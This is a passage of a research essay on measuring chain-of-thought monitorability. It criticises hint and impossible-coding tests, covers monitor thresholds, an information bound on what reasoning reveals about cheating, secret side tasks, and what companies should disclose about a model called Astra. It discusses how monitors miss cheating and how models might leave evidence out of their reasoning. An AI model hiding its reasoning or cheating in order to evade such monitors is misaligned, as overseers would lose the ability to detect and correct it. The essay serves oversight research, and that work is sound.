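All of this assumes that a monitorability score measures whether a monitor would catch real misbehaviour, which is what developers care about. In August 2026, researchers who had tried to reuse OpenAI's published tests argued that evaluation remains an open problem. They said that only the outcome-property tests, such as the impossible coding tasks, provide much evidence about catching harmful acts, and that the other two kinds mainly measure how well a model explains its answers.

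The hint tests use different questions for different models, because a question counts only if the hint changes that model's answers enough. Of 445 difficult science questions, about 16–17% qualified on average for each of three DeepSeek models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. A comparison of the three sizes would therefore partly compare three sets of questions.

The remedy is to keep only questions that qualify for every model, as Wang and colleagues did across loop counts, but this can leave very few. If questions qualified for each model independently, only about two of the 445 would qualify for all three. The real number is probably higher, because answers to some questions are easier to influence than others. Still, a test of model size would need to start with thousands of questions, or with hints strong enough to influence every model.

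The coding tests had a different fault. Some set a length limit that is meant to be impossible, so any program that meets it is assumed to cheat. In one case, the limit was 96 characters and the reference solution had 1,317, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote an honest solution in 93. The test counts this as cheating, so a monitor that correctly clears the model loses points. More capable models will presumably find more of these solutions, which would make them look harder to monitor even though they are only better at programming.

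The critics sorted the passing runs by hand and recalculated the score under stricter definitions of cheating. On the tests with length limits, the score rose by about 17 percentage points, almost as much as the effect of size in the invented example. Before using such tests to compare explanations, researchers should check the labels for every model and report results for each kind of test separately instead of averaging them.

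The tests could also set each monitor's threshold as the side-task prototype did, so that 5% of innocent runs raise an alarm. Unlike g-mean², this compares monitors at the same false-alarm rate. But a reliable threshold needs many innocent runs, because with 120 of them it depends on only about six.

The prototype also mixed two kinds of secret task. Some required visible actions, such as installing a program with a known security flaw. Others required only a calculation and a short note of the answer, so an agent could do nearly all the work in its reasoning. Testing the two kinds separately would help distinguish the explanations. Greater serial depth should mainly hide the calculations, because the model would need to write fewer of them down. If the model had become less inclined to explain itself, which later training could cause, it should also omit its reasons for a simple installation.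 With six main tasks and nine side tasks, the prototype was too small to show either pattern.

### Missing information or a poor reader

A monitor can fail because the CoT lacks the evidence or because the monitor misreads evidence that is there. The explanations based on size and depth are mostly about missing evidence, so a test of them has to distinguish these two causes. Anwar and colleagues offer a way to do this.

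They compare a monitor that reads the prompt and the CoT with one that reads only the prompt. For the best possible monitors, the gain in accuracy from the CoT has an upper limit:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(2 × I)

Here I is the information, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), that the CoT gives about the property of interest, such as cheating, beyond what the prompt gives. If I is 0.02, the CoT can raise accuracy by at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points, however good the monitor is. If I is 0.005, the limit is 10 points.

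A CoT can carry information about a model's output without showing whether the model is cheating. For example, it might reveal which sorting method a program will use but not whether the program special-cases the tests. Anwar and colleagues prove that the total information about the output is the sum of the part that concerns the monitored property and the part that doesn't. A model could therefore write long, relevant reasoning that it needs for its task and still give a monitor no help in detecting cheating.

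A real monitor can fall short of the best possible one in two ways. It may misjudge what the model will do after writing a given CoT, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap. Or it may fail to recognise cheating even when it knows exactly what the model did, which they call elicitation error. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, which are poor at hiding messages in their reasoning.

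An experimenter can estimate elicitation error and the information gap separately. To check for elicitation error, they show the monitor the finished output and see whether it still gets the answer wrong. To remove the information gap, they let the monitored model continue from its own CoT many times and grade the results. If the model cheats in 90% of these continuations, the CoT contained strong evidence of cheating, even if an outside monitor missed it.

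Sampling continuations from each model's CoTs would be a useful addition to the comparison of Sol and Astra, because Sol was the monitor and may have read its own style better. If continuations from Astra's CoTs predicted its behaviour as well as continuations from Sol's did, the outside monitor would be missing evidence that Astra's CoTs contain. If they predicted it less well, Astra's CoTs would contain less of the evidence. The method is harder to apply to agents, because each continuation needs a fresh copy of the environment, and when a prompt makes cheating nearly certain, the CoT can add little to the prediction.

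### What outsiders can test

Researchers with open-weight models can already run small versions of all four comparisons. They can change the loop count in Ouro, or give copies of one base model different later training, as *Monitorability Is Trainable* did. To test size, they can compare models within the Qwen family or repeat OpenAI's controllability test, which covered two open-weight families. They can also train from scratch pairs of small models that differ in depth but have equal perplexity. Vegesna and Dahal's experiments used only one billion tokens of text, very little by current standards.

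Models that small may reason too poorly to have anything worth hiding. Wang and colleagues left out the agent and coding tasks because those were too hard for the available looped models. Outsiders also lack part of OpenAI's test suite, because Guan and colleagues withheld the tests that rely on private or restricted data. The program they released for running the rest only simulates a run.

### What only the companies can test

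To explain the decline in a particular frontier model, a company has to use its own checkpoints, the saved copies of a model from different points in training. For Astra, OpenAI could compare all four combinations of base model and later training by giving Sol's base model Astra's later training, and Astra's base model Sol's. The likely cause would be pretraining or architecture if monitorability depended on the base model, and the RL tasks or grading if it depended on the later training. Testing checkpoints from several points in Astra's RL would take less compute, since they already exist, and would show when monitorability fell.

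Separating the effect of architecture from that of pretraining would require training a model without loops on Astra's data. That would be extremely expensive at full scale, but a company could train smaller models and check whether the effect of looping grows with size. If Astra's network can run with fewer loops, OpenAI could also test it at several loop counts without further training.

A company could raise the loop count after training, as a commenter under *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* points out, so it should run such tests at the highest count it might use.

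### What companies would have to publish

Outsiders can check a company's explanation without the model's weights, but they need more than a benchmark score and a general statement about architecture.

| Information | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Total parameters and parameters used per token | To compare sizes |
| Base-model perplexity on a shared text | To compare pretraining quality |
| Scores with and without CoT on the same tasks | To separate written from unwritten reasoning |
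| Highest serial depth in use | To compare architectures |
| Which models share a base model | To count independent results |
| What the RL graders saw and rewarded | To identify pressure on the CoT |
| Monitorability by task, with the monitor and the number of cases | To compare scores fairly |

Companies have published some of this. OpenAI has promised to report monitorability in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models for as long as it relies on CoT monitoring. It has added results to the cards of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and o3. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers for such reports.

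In the December post, draganover says that OpenAI and Anthropic have both released perplexity figures for some models, and asks every frontier company to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. The figures would be comparable across companies only if each company used the same text and divided the log-perplexity total by the number of characters instead of tokens. A third party could hold the text privately so that no company trains on it.

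*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* recommends tracking the highest depth a company uses in practice, and says the usual range would also help. No open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on its measure. The measure would miss some changes, such as already deep models switching from exchanging text to exchanging internal states. The paper also recommends that companies say when they train a model on text from a much deeper one, because the shallower model might inherit some of the deeper model's problems.

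Some of these numbers are trade secrets. A company could give size and depth as multiples of another model's, which is enough to compare Astra with Sol. It could also give the exact figures in confidence to an outside tester such as AISI, which would publish only whether the company's explanation fits the figures.
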